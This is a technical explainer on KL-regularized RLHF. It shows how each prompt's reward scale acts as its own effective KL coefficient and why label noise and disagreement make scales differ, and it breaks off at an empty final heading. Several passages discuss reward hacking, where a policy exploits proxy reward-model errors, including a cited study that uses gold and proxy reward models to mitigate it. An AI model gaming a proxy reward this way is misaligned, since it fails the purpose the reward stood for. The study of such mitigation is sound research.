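# Per-prompt reward scale as an implicit KL coefficient in KL-regularized RLHF

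## What does KL-regularized RLHF optimize?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a numerical score, called the reward. Further training then shifts the language model towards answers with high reward, while a penalty keeps it close to the version from which this training began. A single number, β, sets the strength of the penalty for all prompts, but its effect on any one prompt also depends on how widely rewards vary among the answers to that prompt. We can see why by deriving the policy that maximizes the training objective.

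### Policies, preference labels and rewards

A prompt x is the text given to the model, and a response y is the whole text it returns. A policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response to a prompt. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying these probabilities across a response gives π(y|x). RLHF usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

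Preference labels record which response a person chose from two or more responses to the same prompt. The choices are noisy. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to language models, showed labelers four responses at a time. On two of their tasks the researchers themselves agreed on the best of the four only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A model of such data therefore has to leave room for chance, and the usual choice for pairs is the Bradley–Terry model:

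P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If the two rewards are equal, the probability that y₁ is preferred is 50%, and if y₁'s reward is higher by 2, it is 88%. The reward model is a neural network, often the language model itself with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

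The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x therefore leaves the predictions unchanged, so rewards of 11 and 13 predict the same choices as rewards of 1 and 3. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) accordingly treats two reward functions as equivalent whenever their difference depends only on the prompt. Comparisons within prompts can't reveal this offset, so a reward of 3 on one prompt and a reward of 3 on another need not mean equally good answers. Changing the gap between rewards does change the predictions under this model. If the gap shrinks from 2 to 1, the predicted preference for the higher-reward response falls from 88% to 73%.

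### The objective and its penalty

With a reward function in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = average over prompts of [ Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ].

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, multiplied by the KL coefficient β. For one prompt,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

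The KL divergence of π from the reference is the average of log(p/q) over responses drawn from π, where p and q are the response's probabilities under π and the reference. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If π always returns the same response, and the reference gives that response probability 1/5, the divergence is log 5, or about 1.61 nats.

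*ARMOR* (2026) points out that this "reverse" KL penalizes responses that are unlikely under the reference, but a policy can drop many of the reference's responses without a high penalty. Dropping them still incurs a small penalty, because the freed probability has to go to other responses. A policy that drops half of the reference's probability mass and keeps the rest in proportion incurs a KL of log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

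The KL penalty guards against errors in the reward model, which learned from a limited range of responses, mostly ones that the reference policy or a similar policy produced. Its scores are less reliable on other responses, so without a restraint, training can find responses that earn high reward but fail the purpose the reward stood for (reward hacking). For Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty also rewards variety. In their style tasks it was part of the task definition, because labelers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they let the policy move further from its starting point, reward rose and the samples became less natural.

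The training algorithm samples responses and gives each one the reward r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), whose average is the objective above. The algorithm only approximates the maximizer, which has an exact formula.

### Deriving the tilted policy

Suppose for now that the policy may take any distribution on each prompt, independently of what it does on the others. The average over prompts then splits into a separate problem for each prompt. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. The task is to choose the probabilities π(y) so as to maximize

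Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ), subject to Σ_y π(y) = 1.

A Lagrange multiplier turns the constraint into an extra term, λ(Σ_y π(y) − 1). At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

r(y) − β [ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0.

Solving for the logarithm gives

log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) = r(y)/β + (λ − β)/β.

The last term is the same for every response. After exponentiation it becomes a common factor, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one determines it. With the prompt back in the notation, the solution is

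π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ).

This is the tilted policy, which multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by exp(r/β) and then divides by a normalizer Z(x) so that they sum to 1. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses to prompt x. It differs between prompts but is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect their relative probabilities. It can't be computed exactly for a language model because the sum runs over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues approximated the tilted policy's reward by drawing many responses from the initial model and weighting each by exp(r/β).

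A zero derivative does not by itself prove a maximum. Substituting the formula for π_β back into the objective settles the matter, a step that *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses to connect this problem with Bayesian inference. For any policy π on the prompt,

reward minus penalty = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals the tilted policy and negative otherwise, so the tilted policy is the unique maximizer and attains the value β log Z(x).

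Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, their rewards are 1 and 3, and β is 1. The weights are 0.8·e¹ = 2.175 for A and 0.2·e³ = 4.017 for B, which sum to Z = 6.192. Dividing by Z gives the optimal probabilities, 0.351 for A and 0.649 for B. The average reward is then 2.298 and the KL divergence is 0.474 nats, for a net value of 1.823. Always returning B would give a reward of 3 and a KL penalty of 1.609, for a net value of 1.391, slightly below the reference policy's 1.4.

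### Offsets cancel

Adding 10 to both rewards gives A a reward of 11 and B a reward of 13. The weights become 47,899 and 88,483, and Z becomes 136,382. Dividing each weight by Z gives 0.351 and 0.649 again, because the weights and Z have all grown by a factor of e¹⁰. In general, an offset c(x) multiplies every weight and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), and the factor cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove this, and also prove that the offset doesn't change preference probabilities. Comparisons therefore can't determine the offset, but the optimal policy doesn't depend on it.

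The result can also be proved without the formula for the tilted policy. Since probabilities sum to one, an offset adds the same c(x) to every policy's average reward on that prompt, so the ranking of policies does not change. The result therefore also holds when the policies cannot represent every distribution.

Comparing the two responses directly removes Z from view. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the optimum in this form:

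log( π_β(B)/π_β(A) ) = log( π_ref(B)/π_ref(A) ) + ( r(B) − r(A) )/β.

At the optimum, the reference log-odds shift by the reward gap divided by β. Adding a constant to all the rewards leaves this gap unchanged, but multiplying them by a factor scales it. The better response need not become the more probable one. In the example, the reference log-odds are −1.386, so B overtakes A only if 2/β exceeds 1.386, which requires β below about 1.44. Yang and colleagues stress that an optimum that still favours the worse response correctly balances reward and penalty for that β, and is not a failure of RLHF.

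### β as a price

The objective subtracts β times a divergence from the reward, so β must have units of reward per nat. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes β as the parameter that "prices movement away from the reference distribution". Dividing the objective by β leaves its maximizer unchanged and turns it into the average of r/β minus the divergence, so reward and β affect the optimum only through their ratio. Doubling β has the same effect on the optimum as halving every reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) also notes that β "can be absorbed into r".

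A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 over prompts from the dataset and responses from the initial model. They used β = 0.1 and β = 0.03 for their two summarization tasks, so each nat of KL divergence lowered the objective by 0.1 standard deviations of reward in one task and 0.03 in the other. They computed the standard deviation over all prompts pooled together, so the spread of rewards could still differ from prompt to prompt.

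The two-response example shows how the optimum moves as the price falls.

| β (reward per nat) | Probability of B | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.234 | 1.468 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 1.809 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.649 | 2.298 | 0.474 |
| 0.5 | 0.932 | 2.863 | 1.266 |
| 0.1 | above 0.9999 | 3.000 | 1.609 |

Lowering β from 2 to 1 raises average reward by 0.489 and the divergence by 0.365 nats, or about 1.34 of reward per nat, which is between the two values of β. In general, as β falls, the optimum moves away from the reference until another small step would raise average reward by exactly β per nat.

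As β grows without limit, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response and the tilted policy approaches the reference. *PrAg-PO* (2026) raised β to 0.04 while training models on mathematics with GRPO (group relative policy optimization, which scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt). The larger coefficient delayed the collapse of training but gave substantially lower accuracy, which the paper attributes to a policy that stayed too close to the base model. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news summaries, but the rewards and algorithms differ, so a coefficient that is strong in one setting need not be strong in the other.

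As β approaches zero, the tilted policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the reference can produce. If several tie, they keep their relative reference probabilities. A response with reference probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because giving it any probability would make the divergence infinite. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every response some probability, so does the optimum, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse onto a few responses. This guarantee is weak in practice because the probabilities can be tiny. In the example, A has a probability of about eight in a billion at β = 0.1.

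### When the policy is not free

The derivation assumed that the policy could take any distribution on each prompt. A real language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a change that improves its output on one prompt can worsen its output on another. The model may therefore be unable to match the tilted policy π_β on every prompt. The best attainable policy is then the one with the smallest average KL(π ‖ π_β), though a policy that minimizes the divergence in this direction can still differ considerably from π_β.

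*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with bigram policies, which choose each token based only on the previous one. At β = 0.02, across eight random base models, the trained policies produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time, but their total variation distance from the target distribution (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event, at most 1) averaged 0.70. Training achieved high reward but lost most of the variety, even though another bigram policy came within 0.36 of the target. Bigram policies are far more limited than a modern language model, so the size of this gap is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but the experiment shows that a small β and a restricted policy can together produce a policy far from the target.

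Incomplete training can also keep a model from reaching the optimum. In an experiment with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues compared a 124-million-parameter model with the estimated optimum and found a significant gap after two million training samples. Longer training largely closed it. They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. In some experiments they instead adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence, such as 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment. The tilted policy is therefore the objective's target on each prompt, but a trained model may not reach it.

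## Why does a prompt's reward scale act as its own KL coefficient?

Multiplying a prompt's rewards by a factor, unlike adding a constant to them, changes the optimal policy, and it does so exactly as a different β would. Take a positive factor c(x), which may differ from prompt to prompt, and train on c(x)·r(x,y) in place of r(x,y). The weight on each response in the tilted policy becomes

exp( c(x)·r(x,y)/β ) = exp( r(x,y) / (β/c(x)) ).

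The right-hand side is the weight that the original reward gives with a KL coefficient of β/c(x). The weights are equal for every response, so the policies are the same. Doubling all the rewards on one prompt therefore halves the KL coefficient on that prompt and doesn't change it on the others, even though the training configuration lists a single β.

The objective gives the same result without the formula for the tilted policy. Writing r for a policy's average reward on the prompt,

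c·r − β·KL = c·( r − (β/c)·KL ).

On one prompt, the factor c multiplies every policy's score equally, so it cannot change which policy is best. This holds even if the policy can't represent every distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* includes a bigram experiment with only one prompt, where valid outputs get a reward of 1 and all others get 0. After training, the most probable of the 27 possible sequences had a probability of 37% at β = 0.5 and 97% at β = 0.1. Raising the reward for valid outputs to 5 while keeping β at 0.5 would give the same optimization problem as lowering β to 0.1.

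Scaling rewards by the same factor on every prompt, as Ziegler and colleagues did when they divided by the pooled standard deviation, only changes the units of β. If reward gaps on one prompt were four times as large as those on another before the division, they are still four times as large afterwards.

### The effective coefficient needs a yardstick

The identity relates two versions of a reward, r and c·r, but gives no reason to prefer either one. A prompt's KL coefficient is therefore small or large only relative to a chosen reward scale. The effective KL coefficient is the one that would give the same policy with reward measured on that scale.

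With raw reward as the yardstick, the effective coefficient is β on every prompt, so it reveals no differences. A more informative yardstick is the standardized reward,

z(x,y) = ( r(x,y) − μ_ref(x) ) / σ_ref(x),

where μ_ref(x) and σ_ref(x) are the mean and standard deviation of reward over the reference policy's responses to the prompt. Rearranging gives r = μ_ref + σ_ref·z. The offset μ_ref cancels and the scale σ_ref divides β, so training on raw reward with coefficient β gives the same policy as training on standardized reward with coefficient

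β/σ_ref(x).

A prompt's effective KL coefficient is β divided by the standard deviation of its reward, and its unit is standard deviations of reward per nat. At β = 0.5, the effective coefficient is 0.25 for a prompt with a reward standard deviation of 2, and 1 for a prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5.

The third yardstick is true utility, or how good the response really is for whoever judges it. Suppose that on each prompt the reward is a scaled and shifted copy of utility, r(x,y) = a(x)·u(x,y) + b(x). The effective coefficient on utility is then β/a(x). If a(x) is the same on every prompt, raw-reward training trades utility against KL at the same rate everywhere, and the spread of rewards is wider only where the choice of response matters more. If a(x) varies, the rate also varies, for reasons unrelated to how much the choice of response matters. Nobody observes a(x) directly, and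 the standardized yardstick doesn't reveal it. σ_ref(x) equals a(x) times the spread of utility, so a wide spread of rewards could come from either. Whether large differences in β/σ_ref(x) are a fault therefore depends on whether they come from a(x) or from the spread of utility.

Some ways of normalizing a prompt's rewards are not equivalent to changing its KL coefficient. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) uses a "calibrated reward", the probability that a response scores higher than a fresh response from the reference policy, with ties counting half. This reward always lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying the raw rewards by a positive constant does not change it. But calibration shrinks some reward gaps on a prompt more than others, so in general no single value of β on the calibrated scale reproduces the raw-reward policy.

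### Two prompts under one β

Suppose two prompts each have two possible responses, and the reference policy returns either one with equal probability. The better response's reward is higher by 0.5 on the first prompt and by 2 on the second. Training uses β = 0.5 for both prompts.

The reference log-odds are zero, so the optimal log-odds equal the reward gap divided by β, which is 1 on the first prompt and 4 on the second. The optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 73% on the first prompt and 98% on the second. Its KL divergence from the reference is about 0.11 nats on the first prompt and 0.60 nats on the second, more than five times as large.

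The second prompt would need a coefficient of 2 to bring its policy to 73%, since 2/2 = 0.5/0.5. A coefficient of 0.125 on the first prompt would bring its policy to 98%. Standardizing the rewards gives the same comparison. With two equally likely responses, the standard deviation is half the gap, or 0.25 for the first prompt and 1 for the second, so the effective coefficients are 0.5/0.25 = 2 and 0.5/1 = 0.5.

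If the reward accurately measures utility, this outcome is sensible, because the second prompt offers four times as much to gain. But if the two choices matter equally and the reward model just scores the second difference on a larger scale, the policy moves further from the reference on the second prompt without a good reason. The rewards and the resulting policies are the same in both cases.

### How far the policy moves

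For prompts with many responses, one function of the rewards gives both the average reward and the KL divergence at every β. Fix a prompt, write λ for 1/β, and define

K(λ) = log E_ref[ exp(λr) ],

where E_ref is the average over responses from the reference policy. K(λ) is the logarithm of the normalizer Z from the previous section, now treated as a function of the strength of the tilt. Statisticians call it the cumulant generating function of the reward. Differentiating once gives

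K′(λ) = E_ref[ r·exp(λr) ] / E_ref[ exp(λr) ].

This is the mean reward under the tilted policy. Differentiating again gives K″(λ), the variance of reward under that policy.

The KL divergence follows from the formula for the tilted policy, by which log( π_β(y)/π_ref(y) ) = λr(y) − K(λ). Averaging both sides over the tilted policy's responses gives

KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) = λK′(λ) − K(λ).

The derivative of this expression with respect to λ is K′(λ) + λK″(λ) − K′(λ) = λK″(λ). K″(λ) is a variance, so it can't be negative, and the divergence never falls as the tilt grows stronger. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove these formulas for policies in control tasks in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, and *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) derives them for a fixed prompt x. Both papers use β for the strength of the tilt, which is 1/β here, so their result that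 the divergence grows with β means here that it grows as β falls.

Multiplying the prompt's rewards by c turns K(λ) into K(cλ). Each prompt therefore has one fixed path of tilted policies that starts at the reference policy, and the ratio c/β determines how far along it the optimum lies. Increasing c or lowering β moves the optimum further along the same path.

A simple approximation covers the first stretch. For small λ, K(λ) is close to μ_ref·λ + σ_ref²·λ²/2 whatever the shape of the reward distribution, and substituting this into the formula for the divergence gives

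KL ≈ σ_ref² / (2β²).

So the divergence depends only on the effective coefficient β/σ_ref. For the first of the two prompts above, the approximation gives 0.125 nats, and the exact value is 0.111 nats.

### The Gaussian case

If the reference policy's rewards follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the approximation is exact at every β. Multiplying a bell curve by exp(r/β) and normalizing the product gives another bell curve of the same width, with its centre further to the right. The results are:

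- mean reward rises by σ_ref²/β, which is σ_ref/β standard deviations;
- the KL divergence is σ_ref²/(2β²).

Doubling the spread therefore doubles the rise in standard deviations, but it quadruples both the rise in raw reward and the divergence. At β = 0.5:

| Reward spread σ_ref | Effective KL coefficient (standardized reward) | Rise in mean reward | Rise in standard deviations | KL divergence (nats) |
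|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The third and fifth columns agree only because β is 0.5. In general the rise in reward is 2β times the divergence.

About one reference response in six would match or beat the tilted policy's average reward on the narrowest prompt, but only about one in 32,000 would on the widest. If a training set contained the three kinds of prompt in equal numbers, the average divergence would be 3.5 nats, and the widest prompts would contribute 76% of the total. An engineer who watched only the average would see a number that doesn't match the divergence on any of the three kinds. Holding every prompt at 2 nats would require coefficients of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, from the narrowest prompts to the widest.

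The Gaussian case is also a limiting one. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the reward that any policy can gain at a given KL divergence. The bound applies to sub-Gaussian rewards, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For every positive λ, the gain is at most

KL/λ + λσ²/2.

This expression is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, which gives a bound of σ·√(2·KL). Substituting the Gaussian divergence σ²/(2β²) gives λ = 1/β and a bound of σ²/β, which equals the rise in reward that the tilted policy achieves. For a given divergence, the most reward a policy can gain is therefore proportional to σ. Here σ describes the tails and can exceed the standard deviation, so two prompts with the same standard deviation can have different bounds.

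### Where the standard deviation misleads

The scale identity is exact for every reward distribution. Comparing two prompts by their reward spreads, however, is exact only if their standardized rewards have the same distribution, because K(λ) depends on the whole distribution and σ_ref measures only its spread. The comparison is least accurate when rewards take few values, have a ceiling or have a long upper tail.

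Rewards of 0 and 1, common when a program checks answers, make a clear example. If the reference policy succeeds with probability A, the spread is √(A(1−A)), which is 0.3 both for A = 0.1 and for A = 0.9. A hard prompt and an easy prompt can therefore have the same effective coefficient on standardized reward. At β = 0.5, the closed formulas in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* give these results:

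| Reference success rate | Reward spread | Success rate at the optimum | KL divergence (nats) | Upper limit on the divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.451 | 0.408 | 2.303 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.985 | 0.061 | 0.105 |

The Gaussian formula predicts a divergence of 0.18 nats for both prompts. The true divergence is more than twice that on the hard prompt and a third of it on the easy one. Good responses are rare on the hard prompt, so the tilt can multiply their probability several times. On the easy prompt, they already have most of the probability, so the tilt can shift little more to them.

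The last column is −log A, the divergence of a policy that keeps only successful responses, in their original proportions. As β falls, the tilted policy's divergence approaches this limit and never exceeds it. The same paper calculates the β that would bring the success rate to 90%. It is 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. If the reference already succeeds 90% of the time, β is infinite, because the policy should not move. The paper applies this result to comparisons between base models, where a fixed β confounds the target with the starting point. Because the formula involves only β and A, the same problem arises across prompts on which one model has different success rates.

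A similar limit applies whenever a prompt has few distinct responses. The divergence can't exceed −log of the reference probability of the top-scoring responses. If there are two equally likely responses and one scores higher, that limit is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Once the policy is near the limit, stretching the rewards further hardly changes the divergence. Widening the gap from 2 to 4 in the earlier example raises the divergence from 0.60 to 0.69 nats, whereas the Gaussian formula predicts an increase from 2 to 8. A large reward scale may therefore change the policy much less on a question with one short correct answer than on a request for a story.

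Long upper tails have the opposite effect. Suppose rewards follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, whose upper tail falls off more slowly than a Gaussian's. At β = 2, the mean reward rises by 1 and the divergence is 0.31 nats. For a Gaussian with the same standard deviation, the mean rises by 0.5 and the divergence is 0.125 nats. At β = 1, the exponential's normalizer Z becomes infinite and no optimal policy exists. The theorems exclude this case by assumption: *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* requires Z to be finite, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* requires rewards to have an upper bound. A language model with a length limit has finitely many responses and therefore a finite Z, but if the tail is long, a few very rare responses can dominate Z.

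Estimating Z from samples is therefore impractical when the effective coefficient is small. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that, for rewards with a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, a reasonable estimate of Z would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. The number is this large because, by the Gaussian formulas, the tilted policy's mean reward is 10 standard deviations above the reference mean, at a divergence of 50 nats, and no sample of practical size contains a response that good. A few dozen samples can give a fair estimate of σ_ref, but they describe only the bulk of the distribution. A strong tilt depends on the extreme top, where a real model may have many responses or none.

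A larger scale also amplifies the reward model's errors. Dong and colleagues prove that if a learned reward is never off by more than ε, the total variation distance between its tilted policy and the true reward's is at most ½·(exp(2ε/β) − 1), in the notation used here. Multiplying a prompt's rewards by c multiplies the errors too, so the exponent becomes 2cε/β. With β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.25. Multiplying the rewards by 4 raises it to 1.98, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1. The bound describes the worst case, and some errors are harmless. An error that is the same for every response to the prompt, for example, doesn't change the policy.

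### Prompts that share parameters

The factor c in front of one prompt's problem has no effect while the policy is unrestricted, because the prompts are then separate problems, as the proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) makes explicit. When prompts share parameters, the same parameters must maximize the average of c·( r − (β/c)·KL ) over all prompts. Multiplying a prompt's rewards by c then replaces β with β/c on that prompt and also gives the prompt c times as much weight in trade-offs with other prompts.

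The second effect is easy to see with a crude policy that must return response A with the same probability on two prompts. The reference probability of A is 50% on both. A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's on the first prompt, and B's is 2 higher than A's on the second. With β = 0.5, the best compromise returns B 82% of the time. If the second prompt's reward gap is cut to 0.5 and its KL coefficient to 0.125, each prompt taken alone has the same tilted policy as before, with 73% for A on the first and 98% for B on the second. But the reward gaps are now equal and opposite, so the best compromise returns each response half the time. Counting the second prompt four times restores the 82%.

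The same point follows from the identity used to prove that the tilted policy is optimal. On each prompt, the objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence of the actual policy from the tilted one. With raw rewards and a common β, each nat of this divergence therefore lowers the objective by β on every prompt. With unstretched rewards and a separate coefficient β/c(x) for each prompt, it lowers the objective by β/c(x), which is smallest on the prompts with the largest c(x). The tilted policies are the same in both set-ups, but a model that can't match them all will miss different ones. Replacing a reward scale with a prompt-specific β preserves the trade-off between prompts only if that prompt's term in the objective is also multiplied by c(x).

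The extra weight matters from the first step of training. The policy starts equal to the reference, where the KL penalty has zero gradient, so the first update depends only on rewards. A prompt with rewards four times as large contributes a gradient four times as large. If training stops early, the policy may be much closer to its target on prompts with widely spread rewards than on prompts with narrowly spread ones.

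### Equal targets, different outcomes

An experiment with reference resets tests how much a trained model's quality depends on things other than the target. A reset replaces the reference policy, partway through training, with the current policy. Suppose each round of training reaches its optimum before the next reset. The first round multiplies the original probabilities by exp(r/β), the second multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again, and after k rounds

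π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( k·r(x,y)/β ).

This is the tilted policy for a coefficient of β/k and the original reference. By the scale identity, it is also the policy that β would give if every reward were multiplied by k. On the prompt with a reward gap of 0.5, four rounds at β = 0.5 would raise the probability of the better response to 98%, the same as one round with a gap of 2.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes on summarizing Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for true human preference. It labelled 278,496 pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained an ordinary reward model, the proxy, on those labels. They then trained language models against the proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Their training algorithm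 was a variant of GRPO without its normalization terms, so it did not divide rewards by each group's standard deviation.

One experiment compared two training runs of a 1-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family. One run used β = 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps, and the other used β = 0.06 with no resets. Five rounds at 0.3 have the same ideal policy as one long run at 0.06. The paper compares the runs at step 1,200, which allows six rounds and an equivalent coefficient of 0.05, but the difference is small. At that step the two runs had similar proxy rewards, as the theory predicts, but the run with resets had a significantly higher gold reward.

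A better choice of β did not close the gap. For this model the researchers tried six coefficients from 0.03 to 0.08 without resets, and none matched the resets. They also tried a schedule that kept the original reference and used β/i in round i, so that each round had the same ideal policy as the corresponding round with resets. The schedule did better than a constant β and still fell short. The tuned results for all four models, as the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary, were:

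| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the advantage to the path the policy takes during training. Within each round, the gradient spikes and then shrinks. As it shrinks, the policy settles in a region where small changes to its parameters reduce the reward only slightly. The proxy's errors, measured against the gold model's labels, also shrink in these phases, so the next round starts from a policy on which the proxy is more accurate. The measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others. The equivalence assumes that every round converges, and 200 steps may not be enough for that. Policies can also differ even when their average proxy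 rewards are similar.

The advantage of resets over an ordinary KL penalty does not hold everywhere. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, resets had a win rate of 17.4% against 16.9% for the penalty with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The win rates were 27.1% against 27.6% with the 1.5-billion model, and 49.2% against 52.8% with the 3-billion model. The experiments also changed β for all prompts at once, so they don't directly test differences between prompts. They do show that the effective KL coefficient does not fully determine the true reward. On the summarization task, runs with the same coefficient on every prompt, and therefore the same tilted policies as targets, still ended with clearly different true rewards.

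## Why do reward scales differ between prompts?

A reward model gets its scale from people's choices. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same logistic curve on every prompt, so a fitted reward gap is the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other. On any prompt, a gap of 1 means that about 73% of labels favour the higher-scoring response. Reward gaps are therefore larger on prompts where people choose more consistently, even if the choice between responses matters no more there.

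### Noisy labels

Suppose people choose according to true utility u, but with more noise on some prompts than on others:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( ( u(x,y₁) − u(x,y₂) ) / s(x) ).

The noise scale s(x) is positive, and as it grows the choices approach coin flips. With enough labels, a Bradley–Terry fit finds the reward gap that reproduces this probability. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so only one gap does so:

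r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = ( u(x,y₁) − u(x,y₂) ) / s(x).

The fitted reward is therefore u/s(x) plus an offset. By the scale identity, the effective KL coefficient on true utility is β·s(x).

Suppose that on each of two prompts, the better response has a utility 2 higher than the other. With s = 1 on the first prompt, 88% of labels favour the better response and the fitted reward gap is 2. With s = 4 on the second, 62% of labels favour it and the fitted gap is 0.5. These are the same reward gaps as in the earlier example, where the optimal policy at β = 0.5 returned the better response 98% and 73% of the time. The choice matters equally on both prompts, but the effective coefficient on utility is 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second.

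A utility gap of 2 with s = 4 predicts exactly the same choices as a gap of 0.5 with s = 1, so people who find an important difference hard to judge produce the same labels as people who barely care. Distinguishing the two cases requires other evidence, such as ratings of how much the difference matters, because more labels would not help.

### Disagreement between people

Labels can also be inconsistent because people disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity or the instructions they followed.

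Suppose 70% of labelers prefer response A and 30% prefer B. Each labeler has a utility gap of size g between the two responses and chooses with noise scale 1. The share of labels that favour A is 0.7·σ(g) + 0.3·σ(−g), and the fitted reward gap is the log-odds of that share.

| Each labeler's gap g | Average gap over all labelers | Labels favouring A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 59% | 0.37 |
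| 3 | 1.2 | 68% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 4 | 70% | 0.85 |

If everyone preferred A, the fitted gap would equal g. With a 70/30 split, it can't exceed log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, however strongly people feel. When individual utility gaps are small, the fitted gap is close to their average, but when they are large, it falls well below the average. Disagreement therefore compresses a prompt's rewards unevenly, so a single noise scale s(x) describes the result only approximately.

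Pooling can even reverse a gap. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, while the low-income minority badly needs the information. If 80% of customers have high incomes and everyone always picks the response that suits them, the fitted reward for leaving out the grant is higher by log 4, or 1.39, even though mentioning it has the higher average utility.

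Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer a response to another one drawn at random. They also show that this ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every response. Even then, the distances between rewards depend on the amount of noise. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and two responses differ by 1 in average utility, people prefer the better one 76% of the time and the fitted rewards differ by 1.15. If the standard deviation is 3, those figures fall to 59% and 0.38.

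To detect hidden context, the researchers trained models that estimate the mean and standard deviation of utility for each response. They then calculated the share of total variance that came from differences between the means. On Anthropic's dialogue data, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels. It fell to 0.53 when they combined the two sets without telling the model which instruction each labeler had followed. Mixing the instructions added the kind of inconsistency that shrinks reward gaps, though these figures describe whole datasets and don't show which prompts it affected most.

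Modelling the noise explicitly does not recover a prompt's utility scale. Such a model predicts the choice between two responses from the difference between their mean utilities divided by √(σ₁² + σ₂²), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of those utilities. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations on one prompt by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged, so comparisons within the prompt can't determine that factor.

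### Unanimous labels

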